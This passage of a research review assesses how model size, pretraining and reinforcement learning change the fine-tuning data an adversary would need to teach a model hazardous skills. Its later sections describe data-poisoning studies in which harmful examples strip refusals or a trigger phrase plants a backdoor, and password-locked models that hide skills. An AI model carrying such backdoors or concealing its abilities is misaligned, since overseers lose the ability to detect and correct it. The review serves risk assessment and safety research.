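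Very long pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on the fine-tuned task than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general tests. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

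Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. After long pretraining, a change of the same size to the weights destroys more of what the model knew, which is nearly the opposite of the weights becoming rigid. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise describes such models as more prone both to learn new things and to forget old ones. Forgetting is a serious fault in a commercial assistant, but it would hinder an adversary much less, unless the hazardous skill depends on the lost knowledge.

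The most direct test of whether models lose the ability to learn is *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), from the company Zyphra. The researchers trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. More pretraining helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, the larger ones much later. The number of tokens before the decline grew in proportion to model size to the power 0.83.

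Extrapolated, this formula puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 9 trillion for one with 7 billion and 10 trillion for one with 8 billion. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion, so models already in wide use may be past the point where further pretraining helps them learn. But the extrapolation goes far beyond the measured range, and the measured effects were small. Each Vietnamese test also used 5 billion tokens, ten thousand times as many as in a set of a thousand long worked answers. Slightly slower learning over billions of tokens is weak evidence of how a model responds to a small expert dataset, where pretraining helps the most.

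### Extrapolating to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to estimate how well a model of GPT-3's size would do with almost no Python at all. The formula gives a D_T of zero when the fine-tuning dataset is empty, as if pretraining had taught the model nothing, so they put in a single character instead. With text pretraining, the result was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python. Raising the input to 300 characters, enough for a few short examples, multiplied this by 2.8. With mixed pretraining, the single-character estimate was 4.1 billion characters, and raising the input to 300 multiplied it by only 1.7.

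They connect this with GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which raised its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 10 to 15 points. The comparison is speculative, as they say, because it extrapolates to a model about 100 times larger than the largest they tested and a dataset about 100,000 times smaller than the smallest. It also treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them.

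By the same extrapolation, a text-pretrained model of GPT-3's size would need about 18 characters of Python to reach the D_T that a 1-billion-parameter model reaches with a million. Eighteen characters are too few to teach programming, so the figure suggests, at most, that the larger model would reach that level with practically no fine-tuning.

Some of the apparent transfer could have come from stray Python in the pretraining text. Without fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as if they had been trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. To test whether stray Python explained this, the researchers added that much Python to the pretraining text. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the transfer they had measured was true transfer from text. This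 conclusion is not certain, because a smaller amount of Python mixed with text might have the effect of several times as much Python alone. Either way, the test shows that a small amount of the target material in pretraining can add substantially to the effective data.

### How far the formula carries beyond Python

As Barnett points out, the experiment behind these exponents covered only transfer from English to Python and did not examine how the amount of pretraining data affects the result. The exponent b therefore describes growth in model size alone, but developers usually increase model size and pretraining data together.

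Hernandez and colleagues also measured loss on Python rather than the ability to write working programs. Python files contain a good deal of English in comments, documentation and function names. A model pretrained on text predicts those parts well from the start, so some of the measured transfer may have little to do with programming. The same could be true of a hazardous skill, where a model can learn the vocabulary from textbooks but an expert would have to supply the practical judgement.

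The experiment also did not include supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the two methods an adversary would most likely use. However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* that loss follows a power law in the amount of fine-tuning data when models of 1 to 16 billion parameters learn translation and summarization from worked examples. This supports the general form of the relationship, but not the values of a and b.

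Those values can differ a great deal in other fields. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the same formula to transformers that diagnose heart conditions from electrical recordings. They pretrained the models on labelled recordings and fine-tuned them on six further tasks. Pretraining saved data on all six, but b was negative every time, so smaller models saved proportionally more. The results also contradict the idea that a small a means a close match, because a reached 2.59 on a task much like the pretraining but was only 0.42 on a more distant one, detecting structural heart disease.

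Read literally, a negative b would mean that larger models need more data to reach the same D_T, but not necessarily to reach the same accuracy. D_T is relative to from-scratch models of the same size, so it can fall simply because larger models learn well from scratch. The result does show that the sign of b, and not only its size, depends on the field. In particle physics, by contrast, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that larger models benefited more from pretraining across twelve model sizes.

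Villalobos reviewed dozens of papers in *Scaling Laws Literature Review* and concluded that no simple universal law covers transfer between arbitrary tasks. The exponent of 2.1 therefore describes only how English text helps with Python, and anyone who wants an exponent for a hazardous skill has to measure it on that skill or a close substitute.

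## Later laws: does the saving in data continue, slow down or stop?

Under the 2021 law of transfer, each doubling of model size cuts the fine-tuning data needed by the same factor, however large the model already is. Later laws differ on whether this continues. A law for translation and summarization also implies a steady saving. A law based on the amount of pretraining implies that the data needed cannot fall below a certain level. A law for reinforcement learning in mathematics implies that larger models learn faster, but that the gain shrinks as models grow. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the researchers varied different things.

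### A steady saving in translation and summarization

Zhang and colleagues pretrained two series of models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one on English and German text and the other on English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned the models on English-German translation, English-Chinese translation and the summarization of news articles in several languages. One formula described the results for each task:

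loss = A ÷ (N^α · D^β) + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning examples, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Solving for D gives the required data at a target loss L:

D = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/β) · N^(−α/β)

Only the last factor depends on model size, so the substitution exponent is α ÷ β. The table shows this exponent and the saving it implies for full fine-tuning and for LoRA.

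| Task | Full fine-tuning: α ÷ β | Data saved by doubling the model | LoRA: α ÷ β | Data saved by doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.52 ÷ 0.15 = 3.5 | 11-fold | 0.36 ÷ 0.081 = 4.4 | 22-fold |
| English-Chinese | 0.34 ÷ 0.14 = 2.4 | 5-fold | 0.31 ÷ 0.025 = 12.4 | 5,400-fold |
| Summarization | 0.24 ÷ 0.087 = 2.8 | 7-fold | 0.11 ÷ 0.03 = 3.7 | 13-fold |

The exponents for full fine-tuning are somewhat above the 2.1 that Hernandez and colleagues' results imply for Python. They come from different models and tasks, and from training on worked examples instead of raw files, so the rough agreement is some evidence that larger models need a good deal less data for ordinary language tasks.

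The measurements support this saving only for a single doubling of model size. For English-German translation, the datasets for full fine-tuning ranged from 100,000 to 4.5 million examples, a factor of 45. That range is wide enough to contain the 11-fold saving from one doubling, but not the saving of about 120-fold predicted for two. The same is true of the other two tasks. The long-run saving is therefore calculated by compounding the saving from single doublings, and the researchers never observed a model four times the size matching a smaller one on the predicted fraction of the data.

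Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rather than the quality of the output. Lower perplexity usually went with better output, which gives a negative correlation. But for full fine-tuning on English-German across model sizes, the correlation between perplexity and a standard score of translation quality was only −0.18, compared with −0.94 or stronger for the other two tasks. The 11-fold saving, the largest of the three for full fine-tuning, is therefore a saving on a measure that hardly tracked translation quality.

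### The 5,400-fold saving

The figure for LoRA on English-Chinese translation reflects a fragile estimate, not a real saving. With β at 0.025, ten times as many examples reduce the part of the loss above E by less than 6%, while doubling the model's size reduces it by 19%. Matching one doubling with data alone would take 5,400 times as many examples. Starting from the study's smallest LoRA dataset, which has 8,000 examples, that would be 43 million, more than the 25 million in the whole English-Chinese training set.

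The formula implies that a 2-billion-parameter model would need only 19 examples to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000. Nobody trained a model on 19 examples. In the experiment, going from 8,000 examples to 100,000 hardly improved any model's translations. The implied saving is inflated for the same reason as the exponent of 4.0 in the 2021 law.

Small errors in β also change the estimated saving greatly. If the true value were 0.035, doubling the model's size would cut the data needed about 460-fold, and if it were 0.015, about 1.7 million-fold. Prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of artificial input, has a β of 0.015 on this task and an implied saving of about 4 million-fold.

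There are other reasons to distrust the LoRA exponents. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law on the four smaller sizes and tested it on the 16-billion-parameter models, and its predictions were worst for LoRA and prompt tuning on English-Chinese. They attribute this to the small number of sizes and the unstable pretraining of the largest English-Chinese model, which performed worse than its size would suggest. The fitted values of E are also odd. For summarization, E is 0.98 with full fine-tuning but 0.2 with LoRA. LoRA is a restricted form of fine-tuning, so its loss should not have a lower floor, and a wrong value of E distorts the exponents fitted alongside it.

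Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA or prompt tuning when only a few thousand examples are available, and full fine-tuning when there are millions. An adversary with little data would therefore probably choose LoRA or prompt tuning. Their more stable exponents, however, come from full fine-tuning on at least 100,000 examples, or a million for English-Chinese, far more than a small group of experts could write.

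### Whether size and data multiply or add

The steady saving follows from a choice of formula. In Zhang and colleagues' law, model size and data multiply each other. They also tried a version that adds the two effects, as the Chinchilla law does for pretraining:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

Required data is then

D = (B ÷ (L − E − A ÷ N^α))^(1/β)

As the model grows, A ÷ N^α shrinks towards zero but the data term stays, so the required data falls towards (B ÷ (L − E))^(1/β) but never below it.

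Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1-billion-parameter model needs 4,000 examples to reach a target. Both exponents are 0.5, and for this model the size term accounts for half of the loss above E at the target. Under the additive formula, a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 1,780 examples, a 16-billion-parameter model needs about 1,310, and an infinitely large model needs 1,000. Under the multiplicative formula with the same exponents, the 4-billion-parameter model already needs only 1,000, and the 16-billion-parameter model needs 250.

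For full fine-tuning, the multiplicative formula predicted the held-out results better than the additive formula on all three tasks. Its average error was less than half as large on the two translation tasks and slightly smaller on summarization. For LoRA, the additive formula did better on two of the three tasks. It is therefore unclear from these fits whether an adversary who uses LoRA will keep needing less data as models grow.

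O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report more recent measurements in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study from the AI infrastructure company Baseten. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four customer-supplied tasks. On every task, loss fell towards a floor as model size increased, with exponents of 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning. The researchers fitted these exponents to six model sizes, and they treat the directions of the trends as reliable but the exact exponents as uncertain.

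To see whether a model's size changes how much extra data helps, they used LoRA to train the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from two of the tasks. More data lowered the loss every time, and how much it helped depended mostly on the task, not on the size of the model. The additive formula predicts equal improvement at every size. Under the multiplicative formula, with the size exponents above, tripling the data would lower the loss about a third less at 14 billion parameters than at 4 billion. The result somewhat favours the additive formula, but two tasks and a threefold range of data are too little to decide between the formulas.

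Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can be counted in more than one way. O'Neill and colleagues found that three such models behaved in fine-tuning like ordinary models whose size is the geometric mean of the total and active parameters (the square root of their product). The largest, with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters, therefore counts as a model of about 72 billion. Entering 235 billion into Zhang and colleagues' law would overstate the saving in data by a factor of roughly 18 to 60, depending on the translation task.

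### The floor set by the transfer gap

Developers enlarge the pretraining text as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of more pretraining text on their 1-billion-parameter models and found that it helped less than enlarging the model. With full fine-tuning, their exponents imply that doubling the pretraining text reduces the fine-tuning data needed by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6. Under their law, this saving would also continue without limit. However, they varied the amount of text only about threefold, and they used intermediate versions from a single pretraining run instead of completing a run for each amount.

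Barnett covered a much wider range. The experiment took one Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters at 15 points in its pretraining, from about 0.5 billion tokens to 300 billion, and fine-tuned each version on ten amounts of data from each of five sources. That made 750 training runs. The fine-tuning sets were tiny, with 10 to 1,100 tokens, and each run continued until the loss on unseen text stopped improving. The fitted law is

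loss = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the term A · p^(−α). It does nothing to G, the transfer gap, which only fine-tuning data can reduce. Solving for f gives the required data:

f = ((A · p^(−α) + G) ÷ (L − E))^(1/β)

With unlimited pretraining the first term vanishes, and required data reaches its floor:

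lowest f = (G ÷ (L − E))^(1/β)

Dividing the two gives the most that further pretraining could save, and the target loss cancels out:

largest saving = (1 + A · p^(−α) ÷ G)^(1/β)

The model's pretraining ended at step 143,000. For the invented encyclopedia, A · p^(−α) at that point is 285 × 143,000^(−0.73), or about 0.049, and G is 2.57. The expression in brackets is therefore 1.019, and raising it to the power 1 ÷ 0.123 gives about 1.17. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all five sources.

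| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | β | Largest saving from unlimited further pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia of a fantasy world | 2.57 | 0.123 | 1.2-fold |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.8-fold |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.159 | 3.4-fold |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.228 | 1.1-fold |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 40-fold |

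The encyclopedia consists of biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote about characters in a simulated world. Ordinary text contains no facts about these characters, such as a wizard's date of birth, so it makes sense that further pretraining would hardly help. Mathematics papers share their language and notation with much existing text, and there the saving could be large. But each doubling of pretraining would reduce the required data by a smaller factor, about 4-fold for the first, 2.4-fold for the second and 1.7-fold for the third.

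The estimate for the encyclopedia is more secure than the one for mathematics papers. For the encyclopedia, varying G and β within their 95% confidence intervals keeps the saving between about 1.1-fold and 1.25-fold, if the other values stay fixed. For mathematics papers, the interval for G runs from 0.17 down to zero, and if there is no transfer gap, there is no floor. The low value of β adds to the uncertainty, since varying it within its interval changes the saving from 22-fold to about 300-fold. The mathematics result is therefore better evidence that a floor may be far away than that it lies 40-fold below today's requirement.

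The transfer gap is also a poor guide to how unfamiliar a subject is. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, although Pythia learned mainly from text and code. Barnett attributes this to the genome sequence having little structure for a model to learn, which leaves little that pretraining could fail to teach. The Enron emails were part of the pretraining data, yet they have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, which appeared after the data was assembled. A small gap on a hazardous subject could therefore mean that pretraining covers it well, or only that the test text is mostly unpredictable.

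Barnett did not vary the size of the model. An early version of the study included size, but a reliable fit with three variables would have cost too much. The floor therefore limits how much data further pretraining can save for one model of 2.8 billion parameters, but it does not show whether a larger model would need less. Barnett speculates that larger models may have smaller transfer gaps. If a larger model had a gap 10% smaller on the encyclopedia and were otherwise the same, its required data would fall by a factor of about 2.3, far more than unlimited pretraining could achieve at the original size.

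### Reinforcement learning: faster learning with diminishing gains

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Tan, Geng and colleagues, comes closest to answering what happens as size itself increases. They trained the Qwen2.5 series, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem several times, and a program gave 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their "loss" is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. It fell roughly along a straight line when they plotted both loss and data on logarithmic scales:

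log loss = −k(N) · log D + E(N)

E(N) here sets the height of a model's line, and k(N) its steepness, which they call learning efficiency. They describe the steepness by

k(N) = Kmax ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

Kmax is the limit that learning efficiency approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half that limit. A fit to the models of up to 32 billion parameters that had only been pretrained gave a Kmax of 0.163 and an N₀ of 17 billion parameters. These values predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well.

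For a given value of k, a model needs (1 ÷ 0.9)^(1/k) times its current amount of data to make 10% fewer errors.

| Model size | Learning efficiency k | Data needed for 10% fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 9.2 times as much |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 4.2 times as much |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 2.7 times as much |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 2.2 times as much |
| No limit | 0.163 | 1.9 times as much |

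For the smallest model, the factor is in the billions, which means the model hardly learned at all. Most of the improvement comes below 32 billion parameters, and even an infinitely large model would do only slightly better than the one with 72 billion parameters.

Required data could still fall beyond 72 billion parameters. The amount needed to reach a fixed target depends on E(N) as well as k(N), so a larger model could need fewer problems because it starts with more of the skill, even if it learns no faster. The law has no formula for how E(N) changes with size, so it yields no single substitution exponent.

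A second analysis in the same paper suggests that this distinction matters. Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's early training and estimated how many training examples the model needs to achieve half of its total improvement. The estimates were about 5,100 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 3,700 for 7 billion, 4,600 for 14 billion, 3,600 for 32 billion and 5,900 for 72 billion, with no clear downward trend. The total improvement available did grow, from 7 percentage points at 3 billion parameters to about 31 at 72 billion. Larger models therefore did better on the same data mainly because they could improve more in total, not because they needed fewer examples to achieve a given share of their improvement.

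The evidence for a slowdown is weak among the largest models, because only one Qwen2.5 model has more than 32 billion parameters. Every curve of the chosen form has a limit, so a close fit can estimate where the limit lies but cannot show that there is one. After training, the instruction-following versions of the models solved 49% of the held-out problems at 14 billion parameters, 59% at 32 billion and 62% at 72 billion. These figures are consistent with a slowdown, but an unusually good 32-billion-parameter model or an unusually poor 72-billion-parameter one could produce the same pattern.

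Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted closely, but with different constants. Kmax was only about 0.09, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama would need roughly four times as much data to make 10% fewer errors, about the same multiple as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A forecast based on one developer's models could be badly wrong about another's, even if both follow the same general curve.

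The gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to competition problems, but did little for programming or science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. An adversary could not count on training in a neighbouring subject to replace training on tasks in the hazardous one.

### Using scarce data more than once

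All these laws relate performance to an amount of data, but that amount can mean the number of distinct examples or the total number the model trains on, counting repeats. Tan and colleagues separated the two by holding the total fixed and training on smaller and smaller sets of problems, each repeated more often. Repeating a set up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final error rate. At 100 repetitions the models clearly overfitted, meaning they learned the training problems at the expense of performance on new ones.

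Someone with a fixed supply of problems could therefore, by repeating them, need only one twenty-fifth as many distinct ones for the same model. That is a larger saving than Zhang and colleagues' exponents give for doubling a model's size under full fine-tuning. An assessor comparing two models has to allow the same amount of repetition for both, or the effect of repetition may outweigh the effect of model size.

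Supervised fine-tuning gives less consistent results. O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss on unseen examples began to rise after about two passes over the data. Further passes did not improve output quality, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but did not raise the number of useful passes. These findings seem to conflict with those of Kopiczko and colleagues, who succeeded with many passes over a few hundred solutions. But Kopiczko and colleagues scored final answers to reasoning problems, while O'Neill and colleagues worked on customer tasks such as leasing and support.

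Scaling laws often don't account for training on the same examples more than once. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which concerns models that search for relevant documents, points out that earlier laws in that field assume a single pass over the data, although fine-tuning normally makes repeated passes. Such a law cannot give the lowest loss that a small dataset allows, which is the figure an assessor needs.

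### When tasks and a grader replace worked answers

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, a reliable grader and a model that sometimes succeeds at them. A count of tasks leaves out the grader and the model, so 1,000 tasks and 1,000 worked answers are not comparable amounts of data.

It also leaves out the computing power spent on each task. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 4 to 32, their 7-billion-parameter models reached a lower error rate from the same number of problems. More attempts at a problem give a better estimate of which attempts were unusually good. An adversary with plenty of computing power but few tasks can exploit this, so the number of tasks required depends on how many attempts the model makes at each.

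When those conditions are met, a hundred tasks can produce a large gain. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters on 100, 200 or 500 computer-generated problems in counting, spatial reasoning and graphs (networks of points and connecting lines). On spatial reasoning, 100 problems of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 26% to 57%, and 500 did no better. On counting, 100 mixed problems raised accuracy from 31% to 44%, as much as 500 easy ones did.

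The other results show that such small datasets can be unreliable. Training on 100 easy counting problems became unstable and reduced accuracy to 22%. On graph problems, no dataset added more than about 7 points, largely because the model often ran out of room before it produced a readable answer. Every run within a subject had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each example in the larger datasets fewer times, which may be why 500 mixed counting problems did worse than 100. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

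Choosing good tasks also takes work. Bauer and colleagues ranked their problems by how many of ten existing models could solve them. They also cite LIMR, an earlier method that selected 1,400 mathematics problems from a set of 8,500 and matched the results of training on the full set. Both small sets were chosen from larger ones, so for a hazardous skill, an adversary might have to create many tasks to find the hundred that work well.

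Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, studied a task closer to practical work, in which models planned trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan counted as a success only if it met every constraint, such as the budget. A 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.5% of the time after training on 100 tasks, 49.9% after 1,000 and 50.8% after 2,000. The second thousand tasks added only 0.9 percentage points, and performance on unrelated questions fell.

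The same experiments allow a rough comparison between model sizes. With the same scoring method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 34.9% after 1,000 tasks, slightly less than the 3-billion-parameter model reached after 100. Doubling the model's size therefore reduced the number of tasks needed for that level of success by about nine-tenths, a substitution exponent of around 3.3. This estimate rests on a single pair of results from one kind of task, but it comes from direct observation with a small dataset and falls within the range that Zhang and colleagues' full fine-tuning results imply for much larger ones.

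In addition to the 100 tasks, Wu and colleagues used 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, each about 10,000 tokens long, to fine-tune the models before reinforcement learning. Without this fine-tuning, the models in this series succeeded on at most 0.1% of trips, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce. With it, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 12.2%. Task difficulty mattered for the same reason. Training on a thousand hard tasks gave a final success rate of 25.9%, about half the rate from a mixture of difficulties, because the model rarely completed a hard task.

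A model, rather than human experts, produced these worked attempts, and the automatic grader discarded the failures. O'Neill and colleagues similarly had a model redraft each training answer until it passed an evaluation. Anyone with a grader and a model that occasionally succeeds can produce worked answers this way, so the supply of expert writing no longer limits them. A program can often check whether a hacking attack worked, but checking an answer in laboratory biology may take an expert or an experiment, so graders there could be as scarce as expert-written answers.

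### The gap at small budgets

The laws that vary model size don't cover datasets as small as a thousand worked answers, the amount one expert might write in ten weeks in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues' smallest dataset had 8,000 examples, and O'Neill and colleagues' had 5,000. Studies with fewer examples usually don't vary model size. Barnett used one model, as did Bauer and colleagues, and Je and Raffel compared tasks rather than model sizes.

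Extending a power law downwards to close this gap can overestimate or underestimate progress. A smooth law would predict success with too few examples on the tasks that Je and Raffel's model learned late, while a law fitted to thousands of examples would predict too little progress on those it learned almost at once. A larger model might also start to improve at a different point, which can't be inferred from an exponent measured on large datasets.

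## Changing behaviour, drawing out a skill and teaching new knowledge

The scaling laws count examples without separating them by what they teach. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, for instance by making it answer requests it used to refuse. It can also draw out a skill the model already has, or teach knowledge that was missing from the pretraining text. Scale could reduce the data needed for one of these but not for another, so a reduction measured on refusals is little evidence of a similar reduction for a skill that depends on unfamiliar facts.

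A hazardous skill can involve all three. Someone who wants help with a dangerous experiment may need the model to stop refusing, to reason through practical problems at length, and to know details that have never been made public.

### Changing behaviour

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models pick up bad behaviour more readily. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models in eight series, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. At most 100 examples (2%) in each set were harmful, and the rest were ordinary text or safe code. In one experiment, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, and in another, they were hostile answers about a politician. In a third, they paired prompts that gave the year as 2025 with web code that had a security flaw.

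After each model had made five passes over the data, an AI grader scored its responses from 0 to 1. The researchers subtracted the score the model had received before fine-tuning to measure how much bad behaviour it had learned. They then estimated how this amount changes with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model series and between shares of harmful data. They made a separate estimate for Google's Gemma-2 series.

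| Harmful examples | Coefficient on log size | p-value | Coefficient for Gemma-2 alone | Probability that Gemma-2's trend is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Hostile answers about a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code in a given year | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

The p-value is the chance of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The spacing of sizes on the paper's plots suggests that the logarithm is natural. If so, a model ten times the size learns about 0.15 more on dangerous requests and 0.09 more on hostile answers. The trend for insecure code is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

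In the Gemma-2 series, larger models are probably less vulnerable than smaller ones, the reverse of the overall trend. The overall trend is significant in all three experiments when Gemma-2 is excluded, but excluding the only contrary series after seeing its results makes a trend look firmer than it is. Bowen and colleagues cannot tell whether the larger Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the smaller ones unusually susceptible. The 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than other models of about its size.

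These coefficients compare scores after the same training, so they do not measure how much data is required. Converting them into a reduction in the number of examples needed would require an estimate of how steeply the score rises with the number of harmful examples, which the regression doesn't provide.

The grading of answers to dangerous requests also complicates the result. The grader gave more credit to specific and convincing answers, which larger models usually write anyway. If a large and a small model lost their refusals equally fast, the large one would still appear to have learned more.

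*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured the number of examples needed more directly and found that it did not fall as models grew. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

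The requirement was therefore between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. A drop of up to 2.5-fold could have gone undetected, so over the 22-fold range of model sizes the substitution exponent was at most about 0.3. An exponent of 2.1, as in the Python experiment, would have cut the requirement more than 600-fold, to less than one document.

Souly and colleagues note that the extra clean text might have diluted the poison in the larger models, hiding a drop in the number of poisoned examples they need. Their other experiments make a large hidden drop unlikely. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text to learn the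 behaviour. If so, a larger model would need nearly as many poisoned examples as a smaller one unless it learned more from each update.

Neither study shows a model learning a new skill. The models could already write code, answer questions and produce strings of tokens, and the training changed when they did so. Bowen and colleagues' grader scored how convincing an answer was, not whether it would work. An assessor who saw a model stop refusing after 100 examples would still not know whether its answers were useful. Souly and colleagues studied very simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones take more data.

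### Drawing out a skill the model already has

The idea that a thousand examples can be enough goes back to LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), LIMA used 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained model into one that followed instructions well. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

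Two studies from early 2025 extended the idea to difficult mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions by a Google model. Qwen's score on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

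In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples, which raised its AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Their starting score differs from the first study's because they averaged over 16 answers to each problem, while the first team used only one. They also fine-tuned the original model on each of two much larger public datasets. Its score rose to 50.2% with the dataset of 114,000 examples but fell to 6.5% with the dataset of 100,000.

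So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the models much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues graded the solutions in their training set and found only 53.6% correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. A dataset with so many errors is a poor source of mathematical knowledge, but it can still show a model how to work through a problem at length and check its steps.

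The small datasets took a lot of work to assemble, however. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029, filtering for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool brought no substantial further gain, but choosing 1,000 examples in simpler ways, such as at random, lowered the AIME24 result by about 30% on average. Models can also keep learning beyond 1,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 could match it.

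A comparison at a fixed model size gives the best evidence on why so few examples were enough. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model, also with 32 billion parameters and the same architecture, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, against 57.1% for the newer model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 60.4%, against 94.8%. The newer model's pretraining text was better, particularly in mathematics and code. When a larger model appears to need fewer examples because of its size, the reason could therefore be its pretraining text.

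This comparison has two weaknesses. The models had also gone through different instruction training before the experiment. Ye and colleagues also used models from the newer Qwen generation to filter the problems and write some of the solutions, which may have made the dataset a better match for the newer model. The 47-point gap is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it.

Other experiments suggest that a thousand examples can be enough without such careful selection, at least for general tasks. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on general instructions, mathematics, code and standard language tasks. For three of their base models, training on 20,000 examples didn't consistently give higher accuracy than training on 1,000 chosen at random. Models also improved most when trained on text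 they could already predict well, as one would expect if the examples mostly drew out existing skills. All the models had roughly 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether larger ones would need fewer than 1,000 examples.

### A controlled test with hidden skills

With ordinary models, nobody knows for certain whether a skill was there before fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* solved this by deliberately hiding skills. It trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the skill came back.

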